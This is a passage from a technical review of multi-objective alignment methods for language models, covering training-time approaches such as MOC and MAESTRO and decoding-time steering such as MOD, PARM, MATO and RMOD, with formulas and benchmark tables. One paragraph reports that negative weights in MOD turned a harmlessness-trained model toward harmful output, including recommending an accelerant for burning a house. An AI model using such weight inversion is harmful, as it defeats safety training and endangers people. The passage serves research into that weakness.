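| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 |

The penalty applies to scores of (0.9, 0.9), which are equal and both higher than requested, but not to scores of (0.8, 0.2), where one is four times the other.

The threshold lets balanced scores rise to about (0.82, 0.82) before the penalty begins, but it also allows large misses. A policy that scored (0.5, 0.5) whatever the user requested would incur no penalty on seven of the 11 training weightings.

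A suitable reward scale could avoid the problem by placing the targets on the front, as in the fishing task. The scale in the language experiments places them off the front. The normalization used by He and colleagues gives each score a running average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A weight of 0.5 therefore sets a target one standard deviation below average, and even the (0.9, 0.9) in the table is slightly below average.

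The policy can't fix this by improving, because better responses also raise the running average. If the running average keeps up with the policy, scores average 1 across all requests, while the weights average 0.5. The mean squared error over requests is then at least 0.25, well above the threshold, no matter how closely the scores rise and fall with the weights.

Some of the published examples look like what such a target would produce. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the model was asked which superpower it would not want, and it responded by asking which superhero the user would rather be. With equal weights on humor and helpfulness, it suggested enchantments and leather armor to a user who asked how to get close to a crocodile. Both responses are less than half as helpful as a good answer, though they are only two selected examples.

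The reward term prevents the penalty from making responses worse. At (0.9, 0.9), the reward term pushes scores up and the penalty pushes them down, so the balancing step leaves the policy unchanged even though its responses could still improve.

Applied literally, the formula for c would block much improvement. Suppose the weights are (0.8, 0.2) and a response scores (1, 1). If both scores are 0.5 higher than expected, then a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and the two cancel. If the first score is 0.5 higher than expected and the second 0.5 lower, a and b are both 0.3, and training makes the response more likely. Once the error is within the threshold, b is zero and the formula puts all the weight on b, so learning stops for that request. This would explain why MOC's scores follow the weights so well, but not why they are so high. The code may well differ from the formula.

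### Training on each term alone

In an ablation on Anthropic-HH with Qwen2.5-7B, He and colleagues removed one term at a time.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau | Pairs of weightings in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 10.91 | 0.96 | 54 of 55 |
| Reward term only | 6.33 | 0.56 | 43 of 55 |
| Penalty term only | 1.87 | 0.02 | 28 of 55 |

He and colleagues conclude that the penalty is crucial for control, but training on the penalty alone produced no control. This is odd, because the penalty is meant to measure how well the scores match the weights.

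The reward scale offers an explanation. With two objectives and a fixed c, the combined gradient pushes the average score on objective k with a strength of wₖ − (1 − c) × r̄ₖ. For weights of (0.8, 0.2) and average scores of (1, 1), this gives:

| Share of the penalty, 1 − c | Push on the first objective | Push on the second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
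| 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Adding a small amount of the penalty exaggerates the user's request, turning a ratio of 4 to 1 into 7 to 1, which could be why it improves control. With the penalty alone, training pushes both scores down and can satisfy most requests by making all responses mediocre. The very low hypervolume in the ablation is consistent with this.

The weak result for the reward term alone may be specific to this setup, since MAESTRO produced a wide front with PPO on a weighted sum and no penalty. MAESTRO's prompt describes the objectives, whereas MOC's gives only a marker and a number for each. Lee and colleagues did not test MOC, so it isn't clear how much the penalty would help with a better prompt.

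### Averages and single responses

The constraint applies to average scores, so a policy can satisfy it perfectly on a balanced request by randomly producing each of two extremes half the time. MOC's stated objective therefore does nothing to reduce the spread of scores among outputs for the same request.

However, the formula for b uses the scores of the single response, rₖ, whereas the gradient of the stated penalty uses the average, r̄ₖ. If the policy update uses single scores too, it also reduces the variance of the scores, because responses far above or below the average become less likely. He and colleagues show the standard deviation of the scores only as the size of the points in one plot, and none of the metrics they report would reveal a reduction.

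## Choosing which weights to train on

A preference-conditioned policy accepts any weights, but training can cover only a limited number of requests, so developers have to choose which weights to train on. He et al. trained MOC on 11 fixed weightings. Gupta et al., and later Xie et al., drew weights from a fixed Dirichlet distribution. MAESTRO (Lee et al., October 2026) changes the distribution during training so that requests with poor results come up more often.

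Training at nearby weights is only a partial substitute for training at the requested ones. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained separate MODPO models for helpfulness and harmlessness at weights 0.2 apart. For weights in between, they tried using the nearest trained model and merging the adapters of the two neighboring ones. Both methods helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained at the requested weight.

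### How an average hides a badly served request

With a fixed distribution, training maximizes the average weighted score over the requests it draws. Lee and colleagues prove a short lemma about what this average can miss. Suppose 90% of training requests fall in a common region of weights and 10% in a rare one, and compare two policies by their weighted scores:

| Policy | Common requests | Rare requests | Average | Worst |
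|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Lopsided | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 0.2 |

The lopsided policy gains 0.3 on common requests and loses 0.3 on rare ones, which puts it 0.24 ahead on average. In general, if the gain and the loss are both Δ and a fraction ε of requests fall in the rare region, its average lead is (1 − 2ε)Δ. The lopsided policy therefore has the higher average whenever the rare region gets less than half the requests, although its worst score is lower by Δ.

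At α = 5, only 0.2% of draws give one objective more than 0.9 of the weight. A policy could score a full point lower on all requests with those weights, and its average would fall by only 0.002.

The lemma assumes that doing well in one region means doing worse in the other. If a single set of parameters could give the best possible responses at every weighting, that policy would be optimal under any distribution of weightings. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. Neglect of a region must therefore come from the limits of the shared model or from too little training, and both are plausible with a small adapter and one pass over the prompts.

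The requested trade-offs that a model handles poorly depend on the objectives. In Lee and colleagues' PPO runs with fixed distributions, α = 5 worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, it collapsed the Pareto front, and α = 0.5 restored it.

The paper doesn't explain why the pairs differ, but the scale of the rewards could be the reason. The harmlessness and helpfulness scores come from two similar reward models, while the humor score is the raw output of a classifier. If humor scores vary three times as much between responses as helpfulness scores, PPO favors humor whenever the humor weight is above 0.25. About 80% of draws at α = 5 give humor a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, so nearly all of training would push the model toward the same brief, casual replies.

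### Training against an adversary

MAESTRO replaces the average over a fixed distribution with a worst case:

maximize over policies: the minimum over α of the average w·r, with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

The part of the algorithm that adjusts α is called the adversary, because it looks for weights that lower the average score while PPO raises it. The distribution has one α per objective, starting at 1, so every weighting is equally likely at first. Each iteration then has these steps:

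1. Draw weights from the current distribution for eight prompts, and generate and score one response to each.
2. Convert the scores into payoffs between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust α so that weights with below-average payoffs become more likely.
4. Draw weights from the new distribution for 64 prompts and generate a response to each.
5. Update the policy with PPO on these 64 responses.

The adjustment in step 3 is multiplicative, which keeps every α positive:

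αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(−η gᵢ)

gᵢ = average over the eight responses of (R − R̄) × (log wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(sum of all α))

R is a response's payoff, R̄ is the average payoff, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log of the gamma function. The last bracket is positive if raising αᵢ would make the drawn weights more likely and negative if it would make them less likely. With two objectives and both α at 1, the bracket equals log wᵢ + 1.

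Suppose, for simplicity, that a batch has four requests. Two have equal weights and payoffs 0.2 below average. The other two have weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and payoffs 0.2 above average. Then g is −0.05 for both objectives. With η = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used for two objectives, both α values rise by 0.5%, and balanced requests become slightly more common. At that rate, α would take about 315 updates to reach 5, and one pass over the BeaverTails prompts has about 470 updates. The distribution therefore changes gradually, and all weightings get some training early on.

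The payoff in step 2 compares each response with the others in the batch. For each objective, a response's value is the average of σ(r − r′) over the other responses, where r is its own score and r′ is the other response's. For example, harmlessness scores of −1, 0 and 2 become 0.16, 0.43 and 0.92. The payoff R is the weighted sum of a response's values across the objectives. Because each value stays between 0 and 1, an objective with huge rewards can't dominate the adjustment. An objective whose rewards differ only slightly still has less influence, since all its values are close to 0.5.

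Step 5 uses the original scores. The policy has a separate value estimate for each objective, which predicts the response's score. For each objective, PPO computes how far the actual score is above or below the prediction, then takes the weighted sum of these differences.

The policy and the adversary therefore use different scores, and Lee and colleagues concede that the adjustment to α is a heuristic rather than an exact gradient of the worst-case objective. The eight responses also answer eight different prompts, so a low score can come from a difficult prompt rather than from poor handling of the requested weights. This should average out over many iterations, but it makes single steps noisy. The exact form of the payoff seems to matter little, since rescaling each reward to a fixed range gave nearly the same fronts, though it requires knowing the range in advance.

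### Why not train on the single worst weighting?

If the adversary could choose any distribution, it would put all the probability on the weighting with the lowest score, because an average can never be lower than the smallest value in it. Training would then ignore improvements at every other weighting, and its target would change abruptly whenever a different weighting became the worst.

A Dirichlet distribution with a limit on α avoids this. Lee and colleagues keep each α between 0.001 and 100. Even with both at 100, the weight on an objective has a standard deviation of 0.035, so training covers requests from roughly 43% to 57%. However, the worst case is now an average over nearby weights. For two objectives, they show that this average exceeds the true minimum by at most about 0.14 times the maximum rate at which the weighted score changes with the weights.

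A distribution can also put more weight on one objective than on the others, which none of the fixed choices tested could do. In the humor example, a request with 30% of the weight on humor gets a humorous reply even though most of the weight is on helpfulness. Such requests get the lowest payoffs, and the adversary shifts training toward them.

The objective itself has a weakness, though, because a low weighted score doesn't mean the policy can do better on that request. If the Pareto front is a quarter circle, equal weights get the lowest score even under a perfect policy, so the adversary would keep drawing balanced requests after the policy had nothing left to learn from them. Using the shortfall from the best achievable score would avoid this, but calculating it would require the separate models that MAESTRO is meant to replace.

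Lee and colleagues find that weighted scores on BeaverTails are much higher at the ends than in the middle. They conclude that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts between objectives instead of collapsing onto one objective. They infer this from the scores and don't report the values α took during training. Those values would be easy to publish and would show whether α moved in different directions for the two pairs.

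### Results on the assistant tasks

MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume for both pairs of objectives on BeaverTails, with Bone Soups second. The table gives the other metrics, all averaged over five training runs. Higher is better for mean inner product (MIP) and minimum return, and lower is better for the preference gap.

| Metric | Objectives | MAESTRO | Bone Soups | Rewarded Soups | RiC | Panacea |
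|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIP | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.32 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | Humor, helpfulness | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| | Summary quality, faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Minimum return | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| | Humor, helpfulness | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| | Summary quality, faithfulness | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.62 |
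| Preference gap | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.16 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.16 | 1.25 |
| | Humor, helpfulness | 1.11 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 1.35 |
| | Summary quality, faithfulness | 2.15 | 2.26 | 1.96 | 1.32 | 3.14 |

On both BeaverTails pairs, MAESTRO is best on every metric, and most of its leads are several times the variation between runs. The worst-served user gains the most, with a minimum return for harmlessness and helpfulness nearly twice that of Bone Soups.

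MAESTRO scores lower than Bone Soups on the best-served request, whose score is the minimum plus the gap. It gets 1.92 against 2.41 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 2.19 against 2.49 for humor and helpfulness. For the first pair, more than half of the reduction in the gap comes from this lower maximum. The exchange is reasonable because users gain on average, as measured by MIP, but a user who cares about only one objective may still be better off with a specialist. The adversary may not be the cause of the lower maximum, because the KL penalty also constrains a shared policy more than a specialist.

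MAESTRO took the least GPU time to train. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, it took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for Rewarded Soups and 101.94 for MORLHF's 11 separate models. That is about as long as training a single MORLHF model, so the adversary adds very little training time. Its eight extra responses per iteration increase the amount of generated text by an eighth. In the plots, MAESTRO's front is as good as MORLHF's or better, though the averages over five runs don't include MORLHF.

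These comparisons can't isolate the adversary's contribution, because the other methods also differ in how they receive the weights and how they train. Lee and colleagues tested it separately on Anthropic-HH by replacing the adversary with a fixed α of 0.5, 1 or 5 and keeping the rest of MAESTRO the same, but they report the results only as plots. For harmlessness and helpfulness, α = 5 covered about the same range as MAESTRO, with somewhat lower scores along the front. For humor and helpfulness, MAESTRO was well ahead of all three fixed values.

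The adversary's main benefit may therefore be that it avoids having to tune α first. It is less clear that it also beats a carefully tuned distribution, because the comparison covers only three settings, all symmetric. A distribution that favored helpfulness might have done much better on humor and helpfulness.

Lee and colleagues also tested each policy on a pair of objectives it had not been trained on. They took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the prefix, and requested trade-offs between humor and helpfulness. They then swapped the training and test pairs. The policies traced most of a front, far wider than the starting model's. The conclusion that MAESTRO learns a general ability to follow stated preferences is slightly too strong, because helpfulness belongs to both pairs. A policy that has learned to add or remove detail as the weight on helpfulness changes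 could cover much of the new front without having learned to follow requests for humor. A test pair that shares no objective with the training pair would be a better test.

### Where it doesn't lead

MAESTRO's lead largely disappears on summaries of Reddit posts. It has the highest hypervolume, but it beats Bone Soups by only 0.01, which is far less than its own variation between runs. It ranks third on MIP and on the preference gap, and fourth of five on the minimum return, which a worst-case method should improve most.

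Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of conflict between summary quality and faithfulness. If the best response is nearly the same for all weights, the choice of training weights makes little difference.

The rank-based payoff probably contributes too. MAESTRO's weighted scores on this task run from −0.28 to 1.87, a very wide range for such a short front. Most of that range must come from one reward model giving higher scores than the other, so the minimum return mainly reflects the objective with the lower scores. Such offsets don't affect the payoffs, so the adversary doesn't shift training toward that objective. This is sensible, but it means MAESTRO doesn't directly maximize the minimum return it is judged on.

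### A fixed schedule

An adaptive distribution may be unnecessary when the weights act on the model's parameters. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) presents LambdaMix, which trains one adapter per objective and mixes them in the requested proportions. The same weights set both the adapter mixture used to generate responses and the reward used to score them. Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

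LambdaMix uses only four weightings: the two extremes, the midpoint and one random draw. They all start at equal weights and move outward on a fixed schedule. After a tenth of the training, the two extreme weightings each have more than 99% of their weight on a single objective. The random weighting ends up more extreme than the value drawn, so a draw of (0.7, 0.3) would finish at about (0.94, 0.06).

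Training on these few weightings was enough to produce a wide range of trade-offs. With Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved the average helpfulness and harmlessness scores by 1.93 and 1.98. Ten of the 11 test weightings gave trade-offs that no other setting dominated. In a version that varied the mixture but always scored responses with equal weights, the scores moved by only about 0.1. The adapters have to be trained on responses scored with each request's own weights, but they can apparently interpolate between a few weightings.

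In the same experiments, a policy that received the weights in its prompt moved the scores by only 0.30 and 0.38. MAESTRO's wide fronts suggest that prompts can have a larger effect, though Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO. The prompt in their baseline named the objectives with labels such as "pku_helpfulness" but didn't describe them.

### Changing the reward instead of the request

Dynamic reward weighting, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, also changes weights during training, but its purpose is to produce a single policy with a good overall balance. The prompt contains no weights, so the policy can't respond to a user's requested trade-off.

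The gradient-based version sets the weights automatically. They start equal, and each update multiplies an objective's weight by exp(η × influence / μ), where η is a learning rate and μ limits the size of the change. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one. An objective's influence is the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients. For gradients of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0.5), the influences are 6, 4.5 and 0.75, so the last objective's weight falls after rescaling. A small gradient often means that the model has little left to learn for that objective.

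On mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, the weight on conciseness quickly fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the resulting checkpoints averaged 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per answer, while fixed weights that favored accuracy gave the same accuracy with 831 tokens. The shorter answers are useful, but a user who wanted conciseness to count for a third would not have got that balance. The weight on any objective whose gradient opposes the others can fall in the same way, however much a user cares about that objective.

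The other version keeps the weights a developer has chosen and multiplies every reward by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(hypervolume added by the latest checkpoint)

so training takes larger steps after it finds a new trade-off. It still needs a separate model for each weighting. Because the factor is the same for every response in a step, it can't change which responses training favors. In its usual form, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which would cancel the factor entirely. The small gains that Lu and colleagues report for this version with GRPO are therefore hard to explain.

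Dynamic weighting works best when the objectives can improve together. Lu and colleagues found limited gains from it with Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate. A user's choice of weights matters most when the objectives conflict in this way.

### Better averages, unknown spread

MAESTRO addresses cases where the model's average scores miss the requested trade-off at weights that a fixed distribution would give too little training. It doesn't specifically reduce variation between responses to the same request, because the average of w·r depends only on the mean scores. Lee and colleagues don't report how large this variation is, so it is unknown whether a user who asks for equal weights usually gets a balanced response.

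Xie and colleagues report spread for MI-EPO, but they use different base models, training data and evaluation settings, so we can't tell from the published numbers which method follows requests better. The two methods could be combined, because MI-EPO already scores responses under randomly drawn weights and the adversary could choose the distribution. However, MI-EPO learns by comparing two sets of weights drawn from the same distribution. If the adversary moved α to 5, about 35% of those pairs would differ by less than 0.1, compared with 19% under MI-EPO's own settings. It would be advisable to draw the comparison weights from a uniform distribution instead, which would keep them further apart.

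## Steering and selecting responses at generation time

A developer can also apply the objectives' weights while a model writes, without retraining it for each request. Some methods change the probabilities of the next token, while others generate several candidate responses and keep one. To change the trade-off, the developer only has to change a setting in the generation program, but each response takes more computation.

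### Multiplying specialists' predictions

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with one specialist per objective, as Rewarded Soups does, but combine the specialists' predictions instead of their parameters. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), gives each possible next token the score

p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …

where p₁ is the first specialist's probability for the token, and so on. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the specialists give the first one probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and w = (0.8, 0.2). The scores are 0.61 for the first token and 0.26 for the second, so the mix gives the first token a probability of 0.70.

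The rule comes from the formula for the ideal policy. A fully trained specialist gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(rₖ/β). Raising these probabilities to the weights and multiplying them gives π₀ × exp(w·r/β), which is the ideal policy for the weighted sum. The result is exact for whole responses, but MOD applies the rule one token at a time, which Shi and colleagues concede may lower performance.

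The loss can be large. Suppose the hunting question has three possible answers: a refusal, a full answer and a careful answer. The harmlessness specialist gives them probabilities of 0.58, 0.02 and 0.40, and the helpfulness specialist gives 0.02, 0.58 and 0.40. With equal weights, multiplying the probabilities of whole responses would produce the careful answer 65% of the time. But if the refusal and the full answer start with the same word, both specialists give that word a probability of 0.6. MOD always takes the highest-scoring token, so it would never write the careful answer.

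In tests with Llama 2 7B, MOD's Pareto front was generally above those of Rewarded Soups and MORLHF on Reddit summaries. On assistant tasks, it clearly beat Rewarded Soups for every pair of objectives but trailed MORLHF on harmlessness and humor. With equal weights on three objectives, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging.

The specialists must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mix scored 45.1 on a coding benchmark, versus 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone.

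MOD also accepts negative weights. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model recommended an accelerant for burning down a house. Anyone who can set the weights freely can use a model trained for harmlessness to make outputs more harmful, so a provider should reject negative values.

### Guiding a frozen model

Training a specialist for each objective is expensive when the model is large. A smaller reward model could guide the large one instead, but ordinary reward models score complete responses and give unreliable scores for half a sentence. *GenARM* (2024) introduced the autoregressive reward model, a language model trained on preference pairs whose log-probabilities serve as rewards for single tokens. The base model stays frozen, and the next token's probability is proportional to

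base model's probability × (reward model's probability)^(1/β)

Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the first word of a refusal and 0.7 to the first word of a full answer, while the reward model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 1, the products are 0.27 and 0.07, so after normalization the refusal's first word has a probability of about 0.79.

GenARM trains a separate reward model for each objective and raises each one's probability to the power wₖ/β. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with one reward model that takes the weights w as input. A LoRA adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and PARM inserts a small matrix between them, part of which depends on w. At each training step, Lin and colleagues draw random weights and use them to take a weighted sum of one DPO-style loss per objective. Panacea's adapter is a special case of this design.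 When used to adapt the reward model, it reached a hypervolume (HV) of 101.8 and a mean inner product (MIP) of 1.62, compared with 113.4 and 2.59 for PARM's full version.

In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) also train one reward model. They average numerical representations of the objectives' descriptions in proportion to the weights, and use the result to scale and shift features that all the objectives share. Their loss combines the two labelling rules that distinguish the versions of MO-ODPO, adding a loss for each objective to one whose label comes from the weighted sum. Removing the weighted-sum loss lowered HV from 129.2 to 123.5 and MIP from 3.58 to 3.23, which suggests that the two kinds of label complement each other.

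Both papers tested helpfulness and harmlessness on the same safety dataset with Alpaca-7B as the base model.

| Method | HV, Lin and colleagues | MIP, same tests | HV, Xie and colleagues | MIP, same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | | | 129.2 | 3.58 |

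The order by hypervolume (HV) is the same in both sets of tests, which makes it fairly credible. GenARM's mean inner product (MIP) is much less stable, with PARM ahead by 224% in the first set and 54% in the second. The papers used different length limits, 1,024 and 512 tokens, but neither explains why this would affect GenARM so much more than the others. HV ignores dominated points, while MIP counts every weighting, so poor results at a few weightings could have lowered GenARM's MIP without lowering its HV.

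A small reward model can guide a much larger base model. When a seven-billion-parameter PARM guided a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, HV was 121.7 and MIP was 3.46, compared with 114.8 and 1.81 for GenARM. Lin and colleagues describe PARM's inference as k times faster than GenARM's for k objectives. The overall speedup was smaller in their own test with three objectives, because the base model has to run either way. PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48. The saving is larger when the reward models are large. In the UniARM paper's test, where seven-billion-parameter reward models guided a 13-billion-parameter base model, PARM and UniARM both took less than half as long as GenARM.

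### Contrasting prompts

A new objective still requires new training under these methods. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, avoid this with a method called MCA, which steers the model entirely through prompts. Each objective has an expert prompt, which encourages it, and an adversarial prompt, which discourages it. A token's probability is proportional to

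Σ wₖ × (probability under expert prompt k / probability under adversarial prompt k)

Fu and colleagues write the prompts by collecting high-scoring and low-scoring responses to a few questions and asking a stronger language model for an instruction that would favor one kind over the other. This takes no training, but it requires a reward model for each objective.

The ratio does not reflect how likely a token is. A token with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 has a ratio of 2, while one with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01 has a ratio of 6 and becomes three times as likely as the first. MCA therefore excludes any token whose probability under the expert prompt is less than a tenth of the top token's.

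On Anthropic-HH, MCA raised the helpfulness score of Phi-2, a small model, from 1.43 to 1.76 when helpfulness was the only objective. When harmlessness was the only objective, MCA raised the model's harmlessness score from −0.53 to −0.20. Llama 2 models already trained with PPO improved less, from 2.68 to 2.86 for helpfulness and from 2.77 to 2.80 for harmlessness. With two objectives, MCA produced a front of trade-offs between them from an untrained model that otherwise offered only one.

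On that dataset, all three objectives share one adversarial prompt, which asks for answers that are useless, harmful and monotonous. The denominator is therefore the same for every objective, so the weights change only the mix of expert prompts, not the push away from bad answers. Extreme weights can also produce useless responses. With 90% of the weight on harmlessness, the model replied "Hi there." when asked about hurting someone with an ice pick.

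### Weights that change as the response grows

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, need neither training nor reward models. They describe each objective in a prompt and measure how much that description raises the probability of the text written so far:

Rₖ = sum over tokens of β log [probability with description k / probability without it]

MATO then gives more weight to objectives with low totals:

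new weight on objective k ∝ requested weight × exp(−Rₖ/τ)

Suppose the user requests weights of (0.8, 0.2), τ is 1, and the totals so far are 2 and 1. The new weights are (0.60, 0.40). The method then combines the model's predictions under the separate descriptions as in MOD, multiplies the result by the model's prediction under a prompt containing all the descriptions and the requested weights, and adjusts the product in 80 small optimization steps.

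This correction can weaken the effect of the user's request. If the first objective keeps accumulating reward faster, its weight keeps falling until both totals grow at the same rate. These final weights depend on the objectives and the prompt, and hardly at all on the request. In a long response, asking for 80% instead of 50% would change the eventual gap between the totals by only τ × log 4, or about 1.4. Luo and colleagues tried a moving average that gradually discounts early tokens, which limits this effect. On 100 questions, it raised the average preference score from 2.76 to 2.88 out of 5.

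MATO's main test gave four preferences equal weight on each of 945 questions, so it doesn't show whether responses follow the weights. With Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o gave MATO's responses an average score of 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.28 for the best earlier training-free method and 4.19 for listing the preferences in the prompt. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the gain over the plain prompt was larger on the preference that each response served worst, where MATO scored 2.25 and the plain prompt 2.00. Luo and colleagues also varied the weights on helpfulness and humor in six steps, and MATO's Pareto front was better than those of the other training-free methods.

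MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.12 for MOD and 0.05 for RiC. With ten preferences, MATO took 0.56 seconds, or 0.15 when the prompts ran in parallel.

### Protecting the worst-served objective

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, drop the stated weights altogether. Their method, RMOD, tries to maximize the worst case over all possible weights, less a KL penalty. MAESTRO's adversary does something similar during training, but RMOD recalculates the weights several times within each response:

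1. Generate 16 candidates for the next 16 tokens.
2. Use value functions, models trained to predict final scores from unfinished responses, to score each candidate on each objective.
3. Start with equal weights and shift them toward the objective that the candidates serve worst.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest weighted score, and repeat.

The parameter λ controls how much the scores count relative to the KL penalty. Son and colleagues state that a low λ gives nearly equal weights and a high λ concentrates them on one objective, and they find the same pattern in their experiments. However, their optimization problem seems to imply the reverse. For two equally likely candidates with predicted scores of (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the exact worst-case weights put everything on the second objective at λ = 0.5, but 71% on it at λ = 10. The discrepancy probably arises because the algorithm starts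 from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, whose size grows with λ, so at low λ it stops long before reaching the solution.

With Gemma 2 2B as the base model, GPT-4o compared each response with the base model's, using the lower of each response's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. RMOD won 59.1% of the time. Selecting blocks with fixed equal weights won 57.6%, so RMOD's worst-case weights added little here. If GPT-4o judged all 1,024 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Fine-tuning the base model on RMOD's responses won 57.9% of the time, with no extra computation at generation time.

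RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as generating a single response. Updating the weights took only 0.14 seconds of that, and generating and scoring the candidates took nearly all the rest.

| Method | What developers train | Work for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | One specialist per objective | Every specialist |
| GenARM | One reward model per objective | Base model and every reward model |
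| PARM, UniARM | One reward model | Base model and reward model |
| MCA | Nothing | Base model under two prompts per objective, fewer if they share one |
| MATO | Nothing | Base model under one prompt per objective, plus two |
| RMOD | One value function per objective | Base model for 16 candidates |

### Keeping the best of several responses

If each block is a whole response, RMOD becomes a version of best-of-N selection, which generates N responses, scores them all, and keeps one. The usual rule keeps the response with the highest w·r. A short calculation shows how this rule affects the balance between objectives.

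Suppose the responses to a prompt have independent, normally distributed scores on two objectives, with equal standard deviations. Sampling four responses and keeping the one with the highest weighted score w·r raises that score by 1.03 standard deviations on average and shrinks its standard deviation to 0.70 of the original. The spread perpendicular to w doesn't change. With equal weights, this is the spread of the difference between the two scores, so selection raises the weighted score but leaves the balance between the objectives as random as before.

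Other selection rules make a different trade-off. The table assumes equal weights and responses that are balanced on average, and it gives spreads relative to those of a single response.

| Rule for choosing one of four | Gain in weighted score | Spread of weighted score | Spread of the difference between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest weighted score | 1.03 | 0.70 | 1 |
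| Scores closest to equal | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Highest minimum of the two scores | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Choosing the response nearest the target ratio makes the balance almost three times as consistent, but it doesn't account for quality. When the target is equal scores, this method would select a response scoring (0.1, 0.1) over one scoring (0.9, 0.8). For a user who wants balance, the best compromise seems to be choosing the response whose lower score is highest, which loses only about an eighth of the gain and cuts the spread of the balance by a third. Weighted Chebyshev scalarization serves the same purpose for unequal weights, but it needs an ideal point and a common scale for the rewards.

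Conditional reward dispersion (CRD) would be misleading here. Its determinant is the product of the variances in the two directions, so selecting by w·r would cut it by about half (0.70² = 0.49) without improving balance. The problem is worse when objectives conflict. With a correlation of −0.65 and equal weights, 83% of the variance lies in the difference between the scores, and best-of-four selection by w·r removes only 9% of the total variance.

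Selection is limited to the responses the model generates. If the target ratio is one standard deviation from the model's average, there is a 50% chance that none of four samples reaches it. Adding objectives makes selection harder because a response has to match several ratios at once. When Chang and colleagues selected rewrites by their distance from a target, extra attempts soon brought little improvement.

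Generation time grows more slowly than the number of responses, because a computer can generate them together. In Son and colleagues' timings, best-of-16 took about three times as long as a single response.

A developer can also select responses once and train on them. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use MOD to write responses under several weightings, have the models revise them, and keep those that beat both responses in an existing pair on every objective. Fine-tuning on these raised helpfulness scores on BeaverTails by an average of 2.1 and harmlessness scores by an average of 3.0. But these responses are better than the existing pair under any weighting, so they can't teach a model to follow a requested trade-off. In a separate experiment, they trained on datasets with different shares of pairs in which the objectives favored different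 responses. Datasets with fewer such pairs produced higher but generally narrower Pareto fronts.

### Lower temperature

Reducing the sampling temperature, T, is the least compute-intensive way to make responses more consistent. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Applied to whole responses, this turns exp(w·r/β) in the ideal policy into exp(w·r/(βT)), so reducing T has the same effect on this term as reducing β. It therefore changes the average trade-off as well as the spread.

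In the two-response version of the hunting question, with β = 1, the refusal rates are:

| Temperature | Harmlessness weight 0.6 | Harmlessness weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 95% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% |

A moderate reduction makes the two requests easier to tell apart, widening the gap from 10 points to 22. Near zero, the gap disappears.

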